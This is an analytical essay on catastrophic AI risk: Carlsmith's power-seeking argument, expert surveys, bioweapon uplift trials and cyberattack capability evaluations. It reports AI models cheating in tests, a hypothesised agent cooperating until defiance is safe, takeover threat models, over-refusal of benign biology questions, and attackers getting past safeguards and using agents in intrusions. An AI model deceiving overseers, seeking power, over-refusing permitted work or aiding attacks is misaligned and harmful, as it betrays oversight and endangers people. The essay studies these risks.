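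This account describes hospitals and banks well, but it fits AI companies less well because they can put a new model to work on their own code the day it is finished, with no customers to persuade and little outside scrutiny. A good record in minor roles is also weak evidence of how a system would behave in a larger one, if it behaves well only because its role is minor. Carlsmith raises the possibility that an agent with long-range goals might cooperate for years after deployment because open defiance was not yet worth the risk.

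Carlsmith was least sure of premise 3. Some simple systems have learned the wrong goal. Thorstad lists several, including an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Unlike these systems, a modern language model can explain what its designers want. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

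That reply refutes the older fear that a machine would take an instruction literally because it lacked common sense. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act. The answer shows that the model knows what people would think of the plan, but the model could know this and still act otherwise. AISI has caught capable models trying to cheat in its tests, and those models could presumably have said what was wrong with cheating. In training, a correct answer to an ethical question gets a good score whatever the model would do with real power. Still, Thorstad is right that no known case of a misdirected goal, such as hoarding keys, comes near what Carlsmith's conclusion needs, which is a system that would accept the permanent subjugation of everyone alive.

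Carlsmith's 40% estimate took testing into account. He expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system was successfully deceiving its developers, and thought that penalising visible power-seeking in training might help a lot. If tests catch fewer problems than he expected, the estimate is too low.

### From a trillion dollars to everything

The damage has to grow enormously between premises 4 and 5. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a terrible loss but one the world could survive and respond to, so Carlsmith gave this step a probability of only 40%. A failure on this scale would be hard to ignore, and people would have time to tighten controls, withdraw systems and use other AI systems in defence. Narayanan and Kapoor would build up such defences in advance, because they help against many kinds of harm, whatever the cause.

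Several things could undermine the response. If the safe way of building a system costs more or works less well, careful developers, and the people who rely on their systems for defence, fall behind careless developers. If nobody has solved the underlying problem, new systems may have the same fault as the ones already repaired. Agents that had been behaving well might stop once other failures had weakened the institutions that kept them in check. These problems do not make permanent defeat the natural outcome of a bad accident. But the response to a trillion-dollar failure would start from a poor position, because many earlier precautions would already have failed.

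Premise 6 gets less attention, and 95% may be a little high. Some philosophers deny that a future without human control would be worse, perhaps because the AI systems that replaced people would be wiser or happier. Others note that "disempowerment" covers a range of outcomes, some well short of catastrophe. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems could eventually be right, particularly if they are conscious, but thinks people should choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them by systems they failed to control. Lowering premise 6 to 50% would reduce the original total only to about 2.7%.

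### The case for near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who worked on this problem long before it was widely known, think this exercise gives much too low an answer. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die.

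Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system ends up wanting, because they grow it through training rather than design it part by part. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be at least as remote from its training. Almost no such strange goals would be best served by keeping people alive, they argue, since people use resources and might build a rival, and the superintelligence would win any conflict. They also argue that people would get only one try, because methods that worked on systems too weak to take over would have to work the first time on one that could. They conclude that governments should stop the work everywhere.

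The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but it leaves out an important difference. Developers can observe what an AI system is starting to want and adjust its training, though imperfectly, whereas nothing did this for early humans. Carlsmith makes a related point about chimpanzees, which had no hand in shaping the species that now controls their fate. The claim about a single try is harder to dismiss, because nobody can safely rehearse a situation in which a system is actually able to take over. But the argument does not establish that success on that try is nearly impossible. That conclusion requires catastrophic goals to be the overwhelmingly likely result of training, and Gallow and Thorstad's objections apply fully to that claim.

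Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the method. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver put the chance of passing each stage at about 50%, which made Trump's overall chance roughly 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a chance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, while prediction market prices implied 74%. Each stage Trump passed was evidence that he would pass the next, and Silver had apparently not imagined how different the race would look after four successes.

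Extra stages also lower the product of the probabilities, as in the blackout example, partly because people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 97%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5% but called that number much too low. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument requires six conditions to hold together, whereas Soares thinks any one of several would be enough.

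Carlsmith had anticipated most of this. The probabilities are conditional, and the report calls the overall estimate a lower bound. Its appendix condenses the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. Another version estimates the chance that things go well, at 95%. Carlsmith admits that, after months with the six-premise version, he is not an ideal person to run that check.

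Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so any objection must be that people choose the inputs badly. Bad inputs can also make the risk look too high. Ten routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one if they are independent, but the chance is much lower if all ten first require the same unlikely event. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this point against lists of many routes. The six-premise argument is still more useful than such a list, mainly because people who disagree with it have to say which step they doubt.

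### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Several groups have surveyed large numbers of people for their estimates. The most often quoted figures are now out of date.

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave outcomes that bad a probability of at least 10%. The median was also 5% in a 2022 round with 738 respondents.

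The median estimate changed with the wording of the question. It was 5% when respondents were asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 10% when they were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the fact that a small change in wording doubled the median suggests that many had no settled view.

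Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events, and 80 were experts on particular risks. The participants made forecasts, argued in teams and then forecast again.

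| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The two sides argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but the gap between them hardly narrowed. This suggests that discussion alone is unlikely to settle the dispute.

On some short-term questions that have since resolved, the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and the experts 8.6%, according to a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The follow-up found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-run risk, so these errors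 don't show that the superforecasters were equally wrong about extinction. Underestimating the speed of AI progress matters for premise 1 but has little bearing on premises 3 to 5.

A smaller survey helps explain why expert opinion varies so much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments that AI could take over. Many of the experts whose estimates people cite on AI takeover had apparently never encountered this argument. They may still be right to be calm, but the median expert's estimate does not reflect an assessment of Carlsmith's reasoning.

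Concern about AI also influences who goes into the field and whom they talk to. Carlsmith says that the friends and colleagues who discussed the report were heavily selected for worrying about the subject. Sceptics have their own circles too, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They were surprised to gain supporters merely because GPT-5 was disappointing. They suggest that if a single product can change someone's mind about the future of AI, that person never had very solid evidence for their view.

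### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can price house fires because many houses have burned, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but extinction by AI has no comparable record and no accepted theory, so estimates of it are feelings expressed as percentages. Nobody can check these estimates in time, because a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 10% will have the same score every year until the outcome is known. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* concludes that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and adds that such forecasts distract from harms already visible.

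The facts above mostly support the complaint about precision. If an estimate changes with the author's mood, or doubles when the wording changes, a government cannot use it to decide whether to spend one billion dollars or two.

Carlsmith answers that people bet on the future anyway. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable has acted as though the risk were small, without having to defend that view. A comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly argues that putting the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which is a strong claim about a technology nobody has seen yet. For some decisions, the exact number hardly matters. Tarsney observes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and even the lowest median estimate,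 the superforecasters' 0.38%, implies about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today.

That last calculation can be used to justify almost any measure, but a large expected loss does not show that a given law would reduce it. A worldwide halt would be hard to defend on 0.38% alone, because it would cost a great deal and the estimate could easily be ten times too high. Better tests, incident reporting and the ability to shut a system down quickly are much cheaper and would be worth having at any of the probabilities in the surveys. They would also produce evidence on premises 3 and 4, for which Carlsmith had to rely largely on judgement.

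## Biological and chemical weapons: how much a model helps an attacker

An AI system with no aims of its own can still help people who want to carry out a biological or chemical attack, but it adds to the danger only if it makes them more likely to succeed. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other tools available. Most of the public evidence on uplift concerns biology. For chemical weapons, there is little evidence beyond the opinions of a few experts.

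### Where an attacker might need help

In broad outline, the pathway has five stages.

| Stage | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Intent | Motive |
| Planning | Knowledge |
| Acquisition | Knowledge, money and access to materials |
| Production | Hands-on skill and equipment |
| Release | Some knowledge and some skill |

A language model mainly supplies knowledge, so it would probably help most with planning and least with production. Much laboratory skill, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising. This is the traditional reason for thinking that most would-be attackers would fail in the laboratory, whatever they had read. A model that could reliably explain why an experiment had failed would weaken that barrier, so troubleshooting is a large part of the tests.

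Some evidence about intent comes from outside the tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording allows innocent explanations, but these users were scientists, and the largest experiment on uplift tested novices.

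### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers assign people at random to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model and the other, the control group, has only the ordinary internet. Graders who do not know which group a person belonged to then mark the results. The usual summary is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

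If 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it, the risk ratio is 2. But with groups that small, a gap of five people would occur fairly often by chance even if the model made no difference. Trials need more participants when success is rarer.

Measured uplift also depends on which tools the control group has. A new model could show large uplift over a search engine and none over an open-weight model that anyone could download a year ago. The first comparison measures how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, and the second measures how much releasing this one model would add.

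The outcome a study measures matters just as much. Grading a written plan costs little, but a good plan does not show that its author could carry it out. Laboratory work comes much closer to testing that ability, but it takes months and a lot of money.

Testers usually remove the model's safeguards first, because they want to know what an attacker could do after getting past them and because refusals can make a model look less able than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of test results released with the model on 1 September, explains that many of the biology tests used an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

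### Question tests

The best-known question-based test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for another developer's model, 172 of the questions need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107.

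Experts average 22.1% on the full test. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 55% for Claude Opus 5. Differences of a few points mean little here, since Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 (59% to 56%) under an older version of the testing software.

Still, the models scored 58% on these questions and the specialists 22%, a large gap that is hard to dispute as a measure of knowledge. But the low expert score also limits what we can conclude from the test. Working virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong, so scoring well must be rather different from being able to get results in a laboratory.

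Anthropic's two longer virology tasks come closer to real work, since an agent has to complete a chain of design steps. Anthropic treats an overall score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other.

It did much worse on a test of whether a model's designs could evade the screening DNA synthesis companies apply to orders, meeting all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. This result is limited reassurance, because the automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and pass ones that would not. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores show whether a design would function, and plans to drop the test.

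### Planning trials and expert panels

Anthropic has also run controlled trials of how much its model helps with planning. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

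In a group of 8 to 10 people, one unusually able participant can change the average a lot. A trial of this size can detect a very large effect but will probably miss a moderate one.

For newer models, Anthropic also relies on panels of experts. With Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence developed catastrophic scenarios together with the model, then rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. No expert gave a 4, and the median among the biology experts was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

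The same experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible. They were marking plans they had guided themselves, however, and there was no control group.

In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against an invented engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which group, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If a model can largely close the gap between a generalist and a specialist in defensive research, it may do the same for an attacker. The specialists were still better at noticing technical problems that the model had missed.

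The user's expertise seems to matter a lot. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1's output included quantities wrong by a factor of ten, figures that were guesses, and early plans that were too optimistic. The model readily revised its plans when challenged, but users who did not know what to challenge carried the errors forward. A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help, but their plans were only marginally feasible. They also found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

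### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Before 2026, public studies of uplift mostly tested written planning and information searches. The few laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger laboratory study.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, each with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus.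 Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

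The risk ratio for the main outcome is 0.79, so the group with AI did slightly worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a survey of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 17%.

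"No significant difference" is therefore a weak finding, and the other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. It also had more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the effect was positive. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But it still indicates that mid-2025 models are unlikely to give a novice very large uplift.

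One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration limited how far anyone could adjust the main result afterwards.

### Why the results point different ways

The models scored far above experts on virology questions, yet novices who had the models for eight weeks barely did better than those without. This is partly because experts wrote the VCT questions in technical language and supplied the relevant details, while a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In one task, participants who used the models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones because the models frequently suggested incorrect materials.

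Some of the skill was also hard to put into text. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Of the participants with AI access, 40% never uploaded an image, so they never used the models for the kind of image-based troubleshooting that most of the VCT measures. In the cell-growing task, the trial did not detect a higher success rate among the heaviest users of the models than among the rest.

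Each kind of evidence has its own gaps. A test that only asks a model questions doesn't measure whether an attacker has the materials, money and manual skill to act on the answers, or can persist through the weeks of failure before getting a working result. It would therefore overstate the danger from someone who cannot use the answers.

The laboratory trial has nearly the opposite problem. It leaves out the people best placed to use a model, such as trained scientists, who can ask precise questions and spot mistakes. It also leaves out teams, in which one person might have the practical skill and another the patience to question the model. Most of the models it used date from June 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. As of December 2026, those models are about a year and a half behind the best ones.

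It does not cover specialised biological tools either. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task where the general models gave participants poor help. Anthropic now includes a sequence design challenge among its tests and compares its models with 57 people at the leading edge of machine learning in biology. This checks whether a general model has a specialist's design skills, but not what a capable team could do with a general model and specialised tools together.

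On the other hand, the trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. The laboratory already existed, the materials were in an inventory, and participants did each task separately. An attacker would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, which seems right. The results are good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist in one summer, but we can infer very little from them about what a trained microbiologist could do with a model from late 2026.

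### The "cannot rule it out" reasoning

Because the evidence is so mixed, developers have added protections without waiting for proof of uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave serious help towards biological weapons, according to a summary of the model's *System card*.

The reasoning depends on how unequal the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the model gives serious uplift, L the expected harm if it does and nobody adds safeguards, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Safeguards are worth having when

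p × r × L > C

With invented values of L = 1,000, r = 0.5 and C = 10, they are worth having once p passes 2%, so a developer who waited until uplift was more likely than not would add them far too late.

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model reaches the threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as reaching it because it had "conservatively treated" earlier models that way and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable. In the summary at the front of the card, Anthropic is a little firmer and judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has these capabilities.

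This way of deciding is sensible while safeguards have few drawbacks. But classifications tend not to come down, because each more capable model inherits the previous one's classification, whether or not anyone has measured uplift again. It also makes C easy to forget, because the burden falls mostly on biologists and students with legitimate questions.

### The judgements on novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. The barrier to making them is a shortage of people with the necessary expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

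The company has judged each of its recent models to fall short, with varying confidence. In June 2026, the system card *Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1 in September, the company cited the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

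Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported much the same judgement. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated version of that threshold, which covers novel weapons, so judgements made before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

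Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, also stayed below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 16 in each of two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

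The jump from 8.4 to 15 days in seven weeks is weak evidence because the figures are graders' estimates of how long a job would have taken, and the format of these exercises has varied. The one for Mythos 5.1 had five teams and a single scenario. The participants' own opinions are even weaker evidence. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI came to see it as less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

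Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but wants to know what result would have. He says Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by intuition. He sees each model as a little better than the last and expects one eventually to be much more dangerous, perhaps because someone finds a way around the typical failures. He is not convinced that these tests would detect that jump in advance.

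An ordinary-looking rise in a model's average performance can hide a large rise in an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a project needs six things to go right, and an attacker using a model has a 90% chance of success on each of five but only 5% on the sixth, such as strategic judgement. The chance of overall success is 0.9⁵ × 0.05, or about 3%. If an update or a clever user raises the sixth to 90%, the overall chance rises eighteenfold, to about 53%. The average across the six rises only from 76% to 90%, which would look like ordinary progress on a chart.

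The human exercises could in principle detect such a change, because they test the whole project, but they are small and slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Anthropic then released three models between 1 September and 9 November.

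Missing a jump in capability would do less harm than it otherwise might, because the company does not reserve its protections for models that cross the threshold. It put expanded biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 even though it judged both to be below CB-2. Protection is weaker against an attacker who can avoid those safeguards altogether, for example by stealing the weights or getting through the vetting for Mythos.

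### How well the safeguards hold

Once a developer assumes that a model could help with a known weapon, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures these safeguards from outside the developer and repeats the measurement after release. Its benchmark has 542 prompts written by experts with PhDs. Some cover topics that a public model should refuse, either because they are among the most dangerous or because only verified researchers should get help with them. The rest cover ordinary biology that a model should discuss with anyone.

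| Model | Period | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October to early November 2026 | Steady at about 99% | From 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | October to early November 2026 | From 88.5% to about 80% | About 97–99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Earlier repeat test | From 46% to 74% | Held steady |

These changes happened after release, and SecureBio attributes those in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to filters around the models. A refusal rate in a launch document can therefore be out of date within weeks, and the current rate may be higher or lower.

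Strict filters also block legitimate questions. Opus 5.5 refused nearly every hazardous prompt and, until the end of October, most of the harmless ones too. Anthropic had gone further with Fable 5, deliberately launching it with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut those blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The improvement in Opus 5.5 is more encouraging, because it answered many more harmless questions while its refusals of hazardous ones hardly changed.

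A model with a 99% refusal rate may still answer an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer is far from enough to build a weapon. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, while a determined attacker can disguise the purpose of a request and keep adapting. AISI's professional testers, who work this way, have succeeded against every system they have tested so far.

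Safeguards also have to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over the 11 months from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. In the month the gap began, Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out uplift. A refusal test on the public version of Claude would not have found the gap.

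## Cyberattacks by people using AI

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an AI agent can do much of the work itself, and many copies of the agent can work at once. A biological attack, by contrast, requires a laboratory and hands-on skill, which a language model can't supply. There is now little doubt that AI models can break into computers. It is less clear whether people using them could cause mass death, or only more of the theft and disruption that companies already face.

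### When a cyberattack becomes a catastrophe

Even very damaging cyberattacks have killed few people, if any. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which several Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost them about $10 billion. That is ten times the figure in California's law but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. In December 2015 attackers cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand.

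Cyberattacks would probably cause a catastrophe only if they shut down many services that keep people alive at the same time for weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals and water treatment plants would face many more attacks as AI makes hacking cheaper. Axios reported that organisations had only months to prepare (*OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

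Simultaneous failures make slow repairs much worse. If crews can restore k sites a day and an attack disables N sites at once, the last site comes back after N/k days, and the sites together lose about

N² / 2k

days of service. Suppose crews can restore two sites a day. Ten disabled water plants lose about 25 days of service between them, and the last is running again on day 5. A hundred plants lose about 2,500 days, and the last waits until day 50. Ten times as many targets means a hundred times the lost service, and the human cost could grow faster still, since a hospital might have generator fuel for five days but not for fifty. If crews can reinstall software from clean backups, k is large and the crisis is short. If the attackers have wrecked equipment or destroyed the backups, k is small.

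Attacks on finance are a less clear case. A payment system failure that lasts an afternoon is a nuisance, but one that lasts a month could interrupt wages and food deliveries. Any deaths would be indirect and hard to count.

### The argument and the record of misuse

The argument that AI makes such a catastrophe more likely has five steps:

1. AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software about as well as specialists, for very little money.
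2. People who want to cause serious damage, or don't care if they do, get access to these agents.
3. Many essential services depend on the same software, so one flaw exposes many of them.
4. Attackers use flaws faster than defenders repair them.
5. Enough essential services fail for long enough that people die in large numbers.

Evaluations mostly address step 1. For step 2, there are documented cases of people using AI agents in attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had directed the same agent at about 30 targets, including financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic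 estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, though it also reported login details that did not work. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes a steep rise in AI misuse since then, particularly in cyberattacks.

The criminal wanted money and the state group wanted secrets, and neither aim requires killing anyone. States that can already attack a power grid have mostly held back, perhaps because they fear retaliation. AI therefore probably adds most to the danger by helping people who want to do great damage but have lacked the skill. Little is known about how many such people there are.

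Anthropic discovered both campaigns because it could see how people were using its model, which no company can do once users run an open-weight model themselves. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to a leading model gives defenders more time but does not permanently stop the ability from spreading.

### How researchers measure hacking ability

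The simplest test is a capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security flaw in a small system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. A program can mark the answer, so the test is easy to repeat. But the tester planted the flaw and so knows there is a way in, whereas a real attacker does not know whether there is one.

A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. The agent has to explore it, move between machines and keep track of what it has learned. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI records how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

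Researchers can also ask a model to look for unknown flaws in real software. Finding one is very strong evidence that the model could help an attacker, who would want it to do the same thing. If the model finds nothing, researchers learn little, because there may have been no flaws to find. Comparing models this way is also hard, because once maintainers fix a flaw, the next model cannot discover it again.

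Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using real flaws that people have already found. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce a known flaw. But the model's training data may include descriptions of the flaw. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, looked into building a test from serious flaws that nobody had published. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

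### From ten-minute tasks to a whole network

In early 2023, the best models could complete only cyber tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that take an expert more than an hour, according to AISI. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

Progress then accelerated. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

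The ranges show a similar rise.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks with no active defence, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) did not deliberately plant a route through it. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

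After twelve successes in a row, the model's true success rate on this range is very probably above 78%, though it may not be 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about $50,000.

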